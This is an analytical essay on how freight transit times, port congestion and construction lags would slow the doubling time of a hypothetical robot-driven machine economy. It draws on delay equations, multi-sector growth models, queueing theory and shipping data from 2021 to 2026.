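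None of these measures includes time. Antràs and colleagues acknowledge that they set the distance between any two stages to one, however far apart the plants are. A border crossing can take an hour in a truck between Germany and the Netherlands or six weeks in a shipping container. Delays can also grow while the number of stages stays the same. *The Cost of Delivery Delays* (Carreras-Valle and Ferrari, 2025) estimates from manufacturers' inventories that the average shipping delay for American imports rose by 21 days between 2018 and 2024.

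### How long the average dollar spends in freight

*Value-weighted delay* combines the number of stages with the length of each journey. It is the average time that a dollar of value in a finished machine has spent in freight. To calculate it, we multiply each stage's share of the total value added by the number of days that value then spends in freight, and add up the results.

In the pessimist's supply chain, every stage is an ocean away from the next. Five sea journeys connect its six stages: refined metal, magnet, motor, actuator, robot, and installation where the robot will work. At the World Bank's port-to-port average of 44 days per journey, the metal spends 220 days in freight.

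Only the metal makes all five journeys. The value added by the magnet maker makes four, and the value added by the installer makes none. If each stage adds a sixth of the value, the average dollar of value makes (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 2.5 journeys, which take 110 days in total.

Equal shares are unrealistic because refined metal makes up very little of a robot's value. The right-hand column of the table assumes that manufacturers add most of the value at the actuator and robot stages.

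| Stage | Days in freight after this stage | Share of value, equal case | Share of value, late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined metal | 220 | 16.7% | 2% |
| Magnet | 176 | 16.7% | 3% |
| Motor | 132 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Actuator | 88 | 16.7% | 35% |
| Robot | 44 | 16.7% | 40% |
| Installation | 0 | 16.7% | 10% |
| **Value-weighted delay** | | **110 days** | **71 days** |

The longest path is still 220 days in the late case, but the average falls to 71. If we reverse the shares, so that the earliest stages add most of the value, the average rises to 149.

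Prices suggest that the late case is closer to reality. Two recent supply deals set a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Lynas Produces Samarium Oxide in Malaysia, Expanding Rare Earth Production Beyond China* (2026). If an actuator contains 100 grams of magnet, about 30 grams of it rare earth, the rare earth is worth around $3.30 at that price. The rare earth travelled farthest of all the materials, but it would account for less than 1 percent of the value of a $500 actuator.

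Value-weighted delay, multiplied by daily output, also gives the value of the capital in transit. Suppose the chain delivers $1 million worth of installed robots a day, with equal value added at each stage. The goods on the first ship leg are worth a sixth of the finished product, those on the second leg two sixths, and so on up to five sixths on the last. Each leg holds 44 days' worth of goods, so the total in transit is worth $110 million. Multiplying daily output by the longest path would give $220 million, twice the true figure, so value-weighted delay is the better starting point for estimating how much freight slows growth.

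We can use Fally's numbers to check whether 110 days is typical. Fally shows that if every shipment costs the same fraction of its value, the total transport cost in a dollar of product is that fraction multiplied by N, and the same algebra works for time. Counting only tradable inputs other than petroleum, N was 2.03 for cars in 1992 and averaged 1.60 across manufacturing. If every shipment between plants took 44 days, as did the final shipment to the buyer, the average dollar of a product's value would spend 89 days in freight for a car and 70 for a typical manufactured product. Actual delays are shorter because many shipments are domestic.

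Value-weighted delay is part of a broader quantity, the *average period of production*, which goes back to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Antràs and Kulesza (2026), in *An ‘Austrian’ Model of International Specialization*, define it as the average time between paying for labor and selling the finished product, weighted by how much a firm spends at each point. A dollar spent earlier gets somewhat more weight because it accrues more interest. For a process of a given length, the average period is longer when more of the spending comes early, as in the reversed example.

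In their model, the average period also measures how sensitive costs are to interest rates. If it is one year, a one-percentage-point increase in the interest rate raises the cost of the product by about 1 percent. A freight delay of 110 days, or 0.3 years, would therefore account for a rise of about 0.3 percent.

*Measuring the Average Period of Production* (Antràs and Tubdenov, 2025) estimates that period by dividing a firm's inventories by the cost of the goods it sells in a given time. This again applies Little's law, but to dollars instead of actuators, and it also requires steady conditions. The paper finds shorter periods where capital is more expensive, which suggests that firms save time when waiting costs more. Its measure does not separate freight from manufacturing or storage, so it cannot replace the estimates above.

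### What stays close to home

A new factory also needs a building, foundations, roads and a power supply. Ready-mixed concrete starts to set within hours, so it has to come from a plant nearby. Sand, gravel and bricks are heavy and cheap, so they aren't worth hauling far by land. Builders do most of their work on the site.

Producers sell roughly three quarters of the world's steel in the country where they make it. The iron ore may come from Australia or Brazil, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the steel's value. An ore voyage of 18 to 44 days, including port stays, therefore adds about 4.5 to 11 days to the steel's value-weighted delay.

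Most industrial regions make their own cables, switchgear and small transformers, but the United States imports most of its largest transformers, which are among the slowest goods to move.

These local goods lower the average freight delay for a whole factory. Suppose they make up 40 percent of the factory's value and spend an average of five days in freight, while the machinery has a value-weighted delay of 71 days. The average for the factory is then about 45 days. If the machinery's delay were 110 days, the factory's average would be 68 days.

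Some of the freight delay can also overlap with construction. If a factory takes eight months to build, its machines can spend 220 days in the supply chain and still arrive in time, provided the owner orders them early enough. Faster ships would not make this factory open any sooner, but they would reduce the number of finished machines at sea.

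## How much does freight delay slow a growing machine economy?

If every new machine spent 44 days in freight, an economy that would otherwise double every ten and a half months would take about a month longer to double. At 110 days, it would take a little over two months longer. The 44-day figure is the World Bank's port-to-port average, and the 110-day figure is the value-weighted delay of the five-journey chain with equal value at each stage. Both results assume that buildings are shipped too, so the slowdown for a real factory should be somewhat smaller. Slow construction would probably lengthen the doubling time more than slow freight.

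### The delay equation

Suppose an economy has only one kind of capital, a machine that can copy itself. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything. Let K(t) be the value of the working machines at time t, and let a be the value of new machines that a dollar's worth of working machines makes in a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, K grows at the rate a, so a is the delay-free growth rate.

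Now suppose that each new machine first spends a time τ in freight. The machines that enter service today left the factory a time τ ago, when there were fewer machines to make them:

dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, then a time τ ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). The left side of the equation is gK and the right side is a·K·e^(−gτ). Dividing both by K gives the delay equation:

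g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay reduces growth more when the economy grows faster. The easiest way to solve it is to guess g and correct the guess. Binder's rate for plants that run day and night is a = 0.79 per year, and a delay of 44 days is 0.12 years. If we guess that g is still 0.79, the right side comes to 0.718. That is too low, because an economy growing at 0.718 loses less by waiting. Putting 0.718 into the right side gives 0.7245, and repeating the step settles at 0.724. The doubling time rises from 10.5 months with no delay to 11.5. With a delay of 110 days, growth falls to 0.65 per year and the doubling time rises to 12.8 months.

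The factor e^(−gτ) is also the share of existing machines that are at work rather than in transit. This is because every machine that exists now will be in service a time τ from now, and the stock in service will by then have grown by a factor of e^(gτ). With a 44-day delay, about 92 percent of machines are at work, so the growth rate is 92 percent of 0.79, or roughly 0.72. With a 110-day delay, only 82 percent are at work.

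### The 0.69τ rule

The doubling time T is 0.693/g. If T₀ is the doubling time without delay, the equation becomes T = T₀·e^(gτ). When gτ is small, e^(gτ) is close to 1 + gτ, and g is close to a, so

T ≈ T₀ + T₀·a·τ

But T₀ is 0.693/a, so T₀·a is always 0.693, and the last term is about 0.69τ. A short delay therefore lengthens the doubling time by about 69 percent of the delay, however fast the economy grows. The rule gives 30 extra days for a 44-day delay, close to the exact answer of 29, but it overstates the effect of longer delays, giving 76 days instead of 69 for a 110-day delay.

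The table applies the exact equation to three of Binder's growth rates: one for present factory hours, one for round-the-clock work with ordinary stoppages, and one for plants that never stop. The 71-day column is for the chain in which manufacturers add most of the value late.

| Delay-free growth rate, per year | Doubling time with no delay | 44 days | 71 days | 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
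| 0.56 | 14.9 months | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.79 | 10.5 months | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| 1.26 | 6.6 months | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

The 44-day delay adds about a month to the doubling time in every row. That is a 7 percent increase in the first row and a 14 percent increase in the last, where the economy grows faster. In economies that double in weeks, the approximation is no longer accurate and delay becomes the main limit on growth.

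Whether an extra month per doubling is a large delay depends on how we measure it. After ten years, an economy growing at 0.79 per year would be about 2,700 times its original size, while one slowed by freight to 0.724 would be about 1,400 times, or about half as large. The slower economy would still reach 2,700 times its original size, about 11 months later. The difference in size is probably more relevant for comparing two rival countries, while the 11-month delay is more relevant for estimating when an industrial explosion would happen.

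Wear makes the delay slow growth slightly more, because replacements also have to be shipped. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent. If the average loss is 9 percent a year, the growth rate with a 44-day delay is 0.717 instead of 0.724.

Economists call this kind of delay *time-to-build*. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a growth model in which output depends on the capital that existed a fixed time ago. If nobody in that model consumes anything, steady growth follows the delay equation. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that the model has exactly one steady growth path and that the economy approaches it in waves. Uneven past investment causes the waves. If a port closes for two weeks, fewer machines enter service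 one delay later, so factories make fewer machines, and a smaller dip follows after another delay. With delays of 44 to 110 days, the waves would almost disappear within a year.

Freight delay adds far more to costs in a fast-growing machine economy than in ordinary trade. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a 110-day delay adds about 1.5 percent to the cost of a machine. In an economy growing at 0.65 a year, it adds 22 percent, because the capital in the machine could have been multiplying. Antràs and Kulesza, whose model also covers shipment delays, find that countries with low interest rates typically gain an advantage in goods with long production periods. A machine economy would resemble a country with an extremely high interest rate, so goods with long supply chains would become relatively expensive.

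### Lags in a model with 398 sectors

Real economies have many kinds of capital with different delays. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* handles this with a balance sheet for each of 398 goods, to which it adds robots and computing. Everything the economy makes of a good must go somewhere. Some of it is used up in making other goods, as steel is in cars. Some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. If nobody consumes or exports anything and every sector grows at the same rate g, the balance is

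x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of outputs. Per dollar of a sector's output, A is how much of each good the sector uses up, D is how much it needs for replacement, and B is how much it holds as capital. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which the balance can hold.

Binder adds delay by multiplying each capital good's row in B by e^(gτ), where τ is the lag for that good. As in the one-sector case, a lathe that leaves the factory today enters service τ later, when the economy is e^(gτ) times as large, so factories must make e^(gτ) times as many lathes now as they would without the lag. With one sector, the balance reduces to the delay equation.

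The measured cost of capital already includes some of the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year construction lag adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory, because investors' money is idle during that time. Strictly, the model should include only the cost of delay beyond that amount. Binder leaves out this correction because the growth rate is so much higher than the interest rate.

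The model uses two lags, one for structures and one for everything else. The table gives the annual growth rate for each combination of lags, assuming that plants run around the clock and that robots and computers are paid for.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.50 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years (37 days) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
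| 0.25 years (91 days) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years (183 days) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The first column best isolates the effect of freight, since machines have to be shipped and concrete mostly does not. Its growth rates of 0.79, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64 correspond to doubling times of 10.5, 11.1, 11.9 and 13.0 months. Interpolation between the rows gives growth of about 0.74 for a 44-day lag on equipment (doubling in 11.2 months), 0.72 for a 71-day lag (11.6 months) and 0.69 for a 110-day lag (12.1 months). These doubling times are all shorter than in the one-sector model, where buildings had to be shipped too.

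The 71-day figure seems the most realistic of the three for machinery shipped across an ocean between every stage. If it is right, freight adds about 10 percent to the doubling time.

### Why construction matters more

A delay to structures slows growth no more than an equally long delay to equipment. A quarter-year delay reduces growth to 0.73 when it affects structures and to 0.70 when it affects equipment. The effects are similar because structures make up about 49 percent of the model's capital by value.

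Construction matters more because it takes much longer. Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder counts only about half of that as lag, because builders commit materials gradually until just before the factory opens. The resulting lag of six months to a year reduces growth to between 0.68 and 0.60 if equipment arrives instantly. That adds roughly 1.7 to 3.3 months to the doubling time, compared with 1.1 months for a 71-day lag on machinery.

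Factories can be built faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months. The resulting lag of two or three months would slow growth about as much as ocean freight does. However, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and conditioning catalysts among the steps that have a physical minimum time.

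The table also shows that the equipment lag matters less when structures take longer to build, because an economy that already grows slowly loses less by waiting for equipment. Adding three months to the equipment lag reduces growth by 0.09 if structures are instant, by 0.05 if they take six months and by 0.02 if they take two years. Estimates that leave out construction time therefore overstate the growth that faster freight would restore.

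Binder's summary estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel. The two lags reduce growth from 0.70 to 0.59. One month is short for equipment, because it has to cover transport, installation and commissioning, and an ocean shipment alone usually takes longer. That may be reasonable in Binder's model, which has no foreign trade. If machines had to cross an ocean and this added 44 days to the equipment lag, growth would fall to about 0.57 and the doubling time would rise from 14.1 months to 14.7.

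### Parts and materials in transit

The model with two lags delays only finished capital goods. For example, steel reaches the lathe maker instantly, but the finished lathe is delayed. The model's capital stock, about $34 trillion for the United States, consists only of equipment and structures, including roads, water systems and public power plants. It excludes inventories, so a growing economy in the model does not have to build up stocks of parts on ships or in warehouses.

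We can add those stocks to the one-sector case. Suppose that inputs account for a share α of the value of each dollar of output and spend a time σ in freight, while finished machines still spend a time τ. B is now a single number, the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Each dollar of output must cover the inputs for future production as well as new capital:

1 = α·e^(gσ) + gB·e^(gτ)

Without delays, growth would be a = (1 − α)/B. With short delays, the solution is nearly the same as in the original delay equation, but with τ replaced by a longer delay:

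effective delay ≈ τ + σ·α/(1 − α)

The factor α/(1 − α) equals α + α² + α³ + …, with one term for each tier. If parts make up 60 cents of each dollar, the parts of those parts make up 36 cents, the tier before that makes up 22 cents, and all the tiers add up to $1.50. The average dollar of value therefore makes 1.5 journeys inside parts and materials and one more inside the finished machine. The total is 2.5 journeys, or 110 days, the same as in the five-journey chain.

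The exact growth rate in this example is 0.643, slightly below the 0.65 for a single 110-day delay. It is lower because the cost of waiting compounds, so a dollar that waits 220 days costs the economy more than two dollars that wait 110 days each. For the chain that adds most of its value late, the spread of delays reduces growth from 0.691 to 0.688. Value-weighted delay is therefore a good enough guide when doublings take about a year.

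Value-weighted delay can also serve as the equipment lag in the two-lag model, as with the 71 days above. Adding a separate delay on parts would then count the parts' earlier journeys twice.

In a model with many sectors, delay on inputs multiplies the entries in A by e^(gσ), with a different σ for each good. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this approach. It gives each good a production time and a shipping time, each type of capital a construction or fabrication time, and some industries a start-up period for new plants. Most manufactured inputs take one to three weeks to make, but steel takes three days and advanced chips take 90. The shipping times are based on how each good is usually transported, according to the US Commodity Flow Survey, and Binder assumes that AI could shorten them by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

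With these more detailed lags, growth is 0.68. Binder compares this with 0.63 from the simpler model with lags of six months on structures and 1.2 months on equipment, although the earlier table gives 0.66 for those lags. Both comparisons suggest that input delays do not change the result much. However, the delays tested are short, because without foreign trade most steel and motors would presumably travel by road or rail for a few days.

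### Comparison with goods in transit today

World trade in goods is worth roughly $25 trillion a year. If all of it took 50 days from door to door, about the average for container freight, the goods in transit at any moment would be worth $3.4 trillion. If we count only the 46 percent of trade by value that moves in containers, the figure is $1.6 trillion. The true value probably lies between the two, since air cargo and trucks are much faster than ships.

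The United States has $34 trillion of productive capital and accounts for about a quarter of world output. If other countries hold a similar amount of capital per dollar of output, the world has around $136 trillion. Goods in transit between countries are then worth about 1 to 2.5 percent of the world's productive capital.

The delay equation gives a much higher figure. With a 44-day delay and a delay-free growth rate of 0.79, the machines in transit are worth 9 percent of those in service.

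Part of the difference is real, because goods worth about 18 percent of the capital stock cross a border each year today, while the machine economy makes new machines worth 79 percent of its working stock each year.

The rest of the difference comes from the assumption that every machine makes a long journey. Most goods today never leave the country where they are made. If a third of new capital by value spent 44 days in freight and the other two thirds three days, the average delay would be 17 days. Growth would then be 0.76 per year and the doubling time 10.9 months, less than two weeks longer than with no delay. The 44-day case assumes that the economy sends everything overseas, so it is more useful as an upper estimate for a single journey than as a forecast.

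### The first doubling takes longer

All of these results describe an economy that has already settled into steady growth. To reach that state, the economy would first have to shift away from making too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition with 71 sectors. It measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs power and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

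Without lags, utilities double in 2.4 years. A half-year lag on all new capital raises this to about 4.1 years, and a one-year lag raises it to 5.6. Each extra day of lag delays the first doubling by more than three days, compared with about 0.69 days in steady growth.

The delay has a larger effect because the work happens in sequence. The economy needs more machine tools and metal before it can make the equipment for many more power plants. New machines are delayed in transit before they can make other machines, which are then delayed too. The model also starts with nothing in transit, so no new capital arrives until the first lag has passed.

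The time to double rises roughly in proportion to the lag, so a 44-day lag on all capital would postpone the first doubling by about five months. Freight affects mostly equipment, so the delay is probably closer to three months. Both numbers are extrapolations from much longer lags, and a real economy would start with some machines already on order. Even so, freight delay probably slows the first doubling more than any later one.

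### Can extra capacity make up for long lead times?

Chipmaking is the hardest case for these models because chip plants and the machines in them take so long to build. In the comments under the first part of Binder's series, one reader suggested that advanced chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is too small a share of the capital to be the bottleneck, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production." The reader countered that whether more spending could compensate depends on how quickly such a large and complex industry can expand, and that the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling even if it did not appear at the first.

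*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum post, gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, depends on specialized suppliers that have their own limits. The post is about AI that does all the engineering but has no humanoid robots, so the economy it describes is less automated than Binder's.

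Binder's reply is correct for steady growth. If demand for lithography machines doubles every year and each takes 18 months to arrive, ASML has to start 2.8 times as many machines today as its customers need today, which it can do if it has enough workshops and suppliers. The extra machines in progress are capital that produces nothing yet, so the delay slows the economy's growth, but only in proportion to the size of the sector. If chipmaking equipment is 2 percent of all capital and has an 18-month lag, while everything else has none, growth falls from 0.79 to about 0.76 per year, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly half a month.

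The reader's objection is stronger at the start of an industrial explosion, because a company cannot have 2.8 times the workshops on the first day, and those workshops take time to build too. Binder was describing an economy already organized for fast growth, and he allowed that the chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model. Another reader thought lithography would be hard to expand quickly for the most advanced chips but easier for older types. If robots could run on older chips, the shortage might slow the spread of the best AI more than it slowed the building of factories.

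Full automation would remove some present limits on chip production. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people limits how much computing capacity the industry can build by 2034, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do the work of those skilled people.

Someone must also order extra capacity in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors in AI would rather expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the results of each step before paying for the next. Longer lead times slow this sequence because each step takes longer to produce results. A second factory does not help unless the investor is willing to build it before seeing what the first one achieves. The steady-growth equations assume that planners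 know what the economy will need one delay ahead and order it on time.

The effect of extra capacity therefore depends on what makes up the lead time. Large transformers can have lead times of several years, but the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the time to make one at about three months. The rest is mostly a queue, which more factories would shorten, so Binder leaves such queues out of the lags. More factories would also increase the number of advanced wafers finished each day, but each wafer would still spend 90 days in production.

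Adding capacity can shorten only part of freight transit time. More cranes and berths can reduce a ship's wait to unload, and more frequent sailings can reduce a container's wait in the export port, but a container from Shanghai to Los Angeles would still spend about two weeks at sea.

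## Would transit times hold if demand for freight surged?

Transit times would hold only if the capacity of ports, canals and ships grew as fast as the cargo. It did not in 2021, when a surge in American demand for goods helped to more than double the time freight took to arrive from Asia. The growth rates for the machine economy are calculated with a fixed delay, such as 44 or 110 days, regardless of cargo volume. In practice, waits rise steeply as a port fills up, and a full port also limits how much cargo can get through.

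### Why waits grow faster than traffic

Ships arrive at uneven intervals and take different amounts of time to unload, so a berth can be empty on Monday and have three ships waiting on Thursday. A berth with plenty of free time soon clears the queue, but one that is almost always busy clears it so slowly that the next cluster of ships arrives before it has finished with the last.

The simplest formula in queueing theory covers a single berth with random arrivals and random handling times:

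average wait = S × u/(1 − u)

Here S is the average time a ship occupies the berth, and u is the utilization, the share of time the berth is busy. If S is two days, the average wait is 8 days at 80 percent utilization and 38 days at 95 percent. A 19 percent increase in traffic therefore makes the wait nearly five times as long.

Most terminals have several berths, and a ship can take whichever comes free first, which greatly shortens the wait. The table compares waits with one berth and with ten, again for two-day stays.

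| Utilization | Average wait, one berth | Average wait, ten berths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 8 days | 10 hours |
| 90% | 18 days | 32 hours |
| 95% | 38 days | 79 hours |

In December 2024, container ships waited an average of 6.4 hours for a berth in developed countries and 10.9 hours in developing ones, according to UNCTAD. The ten-berth model produces waits of that length at around 80 percent utilization. The comparison is rough because the averages cover ports of every size, but it suggests that many ports could not handle much more than 25 percent extra traffic. If all cargo doubled every year, it would grow that much in four months.

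Container ships sail to a schedule, so their arrivals should be less random than the model assumes. Perfectly regular arrivals would cut waits at a busy berth roughly in half, but late ships tend to arrive in bunches, which makes the waits longer again. The same reasoning applies to a canal lock, a customs office or the gate where trucks collect containers.

Once traffic exceeds capacity, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a steady length. If 11 ships a day arrive at a port that can handle 10, the queue grows by one ship a day and reaches 100 after 100 days. If arrivals then drop to 9.5 a day, the port needs another 200 days to clear the queue. Throughout, the port unloads only 10 ships a day. In the Georgia example, a longer delay left daily deliveries of actuators unchanged, but a port at its limit would stop those deliveries from growing.

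### The jam of 2021 and 2022

During the pandemic, Americans spent less on services such as travel and more on goods. In March 2021 they spent 37 percent more on durable goods, such as furniture, electronics and cars, than in February 2020, according to *Taking Stock of the Supply Chain Crisis* (2022) by Flexport, a freight forwarder. The figure measures dollars, so the number of containers probably rose by less. Flexport considers the rise in demand for durable goods the main cause of the congestion. Ports also had fewer workers, because infections and contact tracing kept many at home.

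Normally, zero or one container ships are at anchor off Los Angeles and Long Beach, the busiest port complex in the United States, according to Marketplace's *Ship backlog at Southern California's ports eases* (2022). Port Technology's *Boxship backlog at Port of Long Beach, Port of Los Angeles* reports that the queue grew from zero ships in mid-October 2020 to 42 in February 2021. It shrank to nine in June 2021, according to Maritime Magazine, and then grew to a record 109 on January 9, 2022.

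Sea freight from Asia to North America took about 51 days in January 2020 and 113 in January 2022, according to Flexport, which measures from when cargo is ready at the exporter's factory or warehouse to when it leaves the destination port. Air freight on the same route slowed from an average of 7.4 days in 2019 to 15.7 in early 2022, according to Flexport's *Understanding the Air Timeliness Indicator*.

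The queue off Southern California reached zero on November 22, 2022, ten months after its peak and 25 months after it began. FreightWaves' *Zero ships waiting off Southern California for first time since 2020* notes that ships were still waiting off other North American ports. Freight times recovered more slowly than the queue. They were down to 83 days at the start of October 2022 and 69 in early January 2023, a year after the peak. That was still more than two weeks longer than before the pandemic.

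Better management helped clear the queue, but the decline in cargo volume was probably decisive. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers at the ports, credits new queueing rules, changes in how it allocated labor, and shorter dwell times, along with declining volumes. Nathan Strang of Flexport told Curtis, in *How Did the Port of Los Angeles Go From Boom to Bust*, that little had changed except lower volumes and fewer sailings, and compared the situation to a dormant volcano. Worldwide demand for container shipping fell by 1.5 percent in 2022. An economy that doubles every year could not count on a fall in demand to clear its ports.

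Congestion this severe would slow the growth of a machine economy, but by less than it slows freight. Freight times rose by a factor of 2.2, which would turn a 44-day delay into 97 days and a 110-day delay into 244. At a delay-free growth rate of 0.79 per year, the doubling time would rise from 11.5 to 12.6 months in the first case and from 12.8 to 15.2 months in the second. These estimates hold only if the ports can eventually handle all the cargo. If they can't, shipments by sea can grow only as fast as port capacity.

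### Congestion in late 2026

Port congestion was tying up about 12 percent of the world's container ship capacity at the start of October 2026, the most in four years, according to an estimate by the logistics company C.H. Robinson (reported in Schuler 2026, *Port Congestion Ties Up 12% of Global Global Container Shipping Capacity*). East Asia, northern Europe and the Indian subcontinent were the worst affected. In mid-November, another logistics company, DHL, put the figure at more than 10 percent, or about 3.6 million TEU (reported in Schuler 2026, *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns*). The two companies may measure congestion differently, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that congestion had eased.

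The growth in cargo behind this was modest worldwide, with container volumes 5.1 percent higher in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. American imports rose more sharply, reaching a record 2.67 million TEU in October, 16 percent more than a year before, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *U.S. Container Imports Hit Record High as China Trade Surges* (2026). Average delays at the ten ports in that survey rose from 4.2 days in June to 6.3 in October, and New York and New Jersey had the longest, at 8.1 days.

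Typhoons, restrictions at the Panama Canal and war in the Persian Gulf also contributed, so the 5 percent increase in cargo doesn't explain all of the congestion. But these shocks and the heavier load make each other worse. A port with idle berths can catch up within days of a typhoon, while a busy one passes the delay on to other ports. Late ships arrived an average of six days behind schedule in July, and reliability fell at all 14 of Asia's busiest ports, according to ITLN's *Asian port congestion drives sharp fall in vessel reliability* (2026). Some ships skipped ports to get back on schedule, which left containers waiting for another ship or travelling through a different hub.

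The Gulf had the longest queues, and ships at some ports waited more than two weeks for a berth. The Strait of Hormuz had been almost impassable for much of the six months to late August, so trade moved to smaller ports outside it (Offshore Engineer, *Hormuz Crisis Accelerates Gulf Pipeline and Port Expansion*, 2026). At Khor Fakkan, on the eastern coast of the United Arab Emirates, ships waited more than seven days in August, and one shipping line added a surcharge of $450 per container (India Seatrade News, 2026). Meanwhile, AD Ports, based in Abu Dhabi, handled about two thirds fewer containers at its Emirati terminals in the second quarter than a year earlier. The region had spare port capacity, but it was inside the strait, where ships could rarely reach it.

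In the week to August 10, 2026, freight took 37.6 days from Shanghai and Ningbo to Los Angeles and Long Beach, 57.6 days to Rotterdam and 66.1 days to New York and Norfolk, according to Flexport (2026). These times exclude the final haul and cover only a few large ports, so they are not directly comparable with the 2022 figures. The time to California was toward the slow end of the ordinary door-to-door range of 22 to 47 days. The time to the East Coast was well above the 31 to 54 days estimated for the actuator's voyage through Panama to Savannah, so 40 days would have been optimistic for that journey at the time.

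### How fast could ships and ports multiply?

DHL expects the container fleet to grow by about 4 percent in 2026. At that rate it would take nearly 18 years to double. The fleet grew by 10.1 percent in 2024, its fastest growth since 2008, according to UNCTAD. That added about 3 million TEU to a fleet that is now about 34 million TEU. If all container freight doubled every year, shipyards would have to add another 34 million TEU in the first year and 68 million in the second.

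By November 2026, ships on order amounted to 47.8 percent of the active fleet. If they all arrived at once and nobody scrapped an old ship, they would absorb about seven months of such growth, but they will take years to arrive. *Container Shipping Faces 2027 Pressure as Huge Orderbook Hits the Water* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the shipping association BIMCO expects the fleet to grow by 9 percent, or about 3 million TEU, in 2027. At that rate, the more than 14 million TEU on order in September would take over four years to deliver. Building one large container ship takes roughly a year once work starts, so most of the wait is for space in the shipyards.

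BIMCO is concerned that there will be too many ships in 2027. It also estimates that a full return to the Suez Canal would reduce the number of ships needed by about 10 percent. That spare capacity would help in an industrial explosion, but freight demand that doubled every year would use it up in less than two months.

Container freight as a whole would not double in the first year, however, because most of it is unrelated to machines. Furniture, bedding, toys and sporting goods made up about a quarter of American container imports from China in October 2026. If machines and their parts filled a tenth of container space worldwide and doubled every year while everything else stayed the same, total cargo would grow by 10 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 31 percent in the third. Even in the first year, cargo would grow more than twice as much as the fleet did in 2026.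 Machine makers could outbid toy importers for space, and after two doublings they would still need less than half of today's capacity, so other importers would bear much of the early congestion.

New terminals take longer to build than new ships. DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, plans a container terminal at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, to handle 2.5 million TEU a year. The company has made it a priority because of the war, but still expects construction to take 24 to 30 months, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dubai and DP World Confirm Plans to Expand Fujairah Port*. The world's ports handle roughly 900 million TEU a year, so doubling their capacity would take about 360 terminals of this size.

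Canals are even harder to expand. In October 2026 the Panama Canal added one daily slot for its largest class of ship, which raised the daily total for all ships by about 3 percent, to 33. Its last big expansion, a new set of locks, took from 2007 to 2016.

Robots could build ships and terminals as well as factories, at a small cost compared with everything else the machine economy would be building. Replacing the entire container fleet, at roughly $12,000 per TEU of capacity, would cost about $400 billion, or 0.3 percent of the world's productive capital. Ports would add to that, but in steady growth the economy could easily afford to run them well below capacity. For a group of ten berths, reducing utilization from 95 percent to 80 percent requires 19 percent more berths and cuts the average wait from more than three days to ten hours.

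As with lithography machines, the difficulty is ordering enough capacity in advance. If traffic doubled every year, it would grow by a factor of 4 to 5.7 during the 24 to 30 months it takes to build a terminal, and a small error in the forecast could fill the new port. Suppose planners expect traffic to double every 12 months and aim for 80 percent utilization when the terminal opens 30 months later. If traffic doubles every 10 months instead, it will exceed the port's capacity by 13 percent on opening day.

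### How small changes in demand become large changes in orders

Long delays also make orders more erratic. Suppose a robot factory uses 100 actuators a week and each order takes six weeks to arrive, so the factory should have 600 on order. One week it uses 110, and the planner expects that rate to continue. The factory now needs 660 on order, so the planner orders 110 to replace the ones it used and 60 more to raise the total on order. A 10 percent rise in use has produced a 70 percent rise in orders. The following week, orders fall back to 110.

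The actuator maker sees only the orders, so it might mistake this for a boom and order even more motors. When swings in orders grow like this from one tier to the next, it is called the *bullwhip effect*. Managers at Procter & Gamble used the name after they noticed that orders for diapers varied far more than babies' use of them.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived the standard formula. It applies to a buyer who forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods and places a new order every period:

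variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If demand varies randomly around a constant mean and the buyer forecasts it from a 12-week average, a six-week lead time makes the variance of orders at least 2.5 times the variance of demand. Doubling the lead time to 12 weeks raises that minimum to 5 times.

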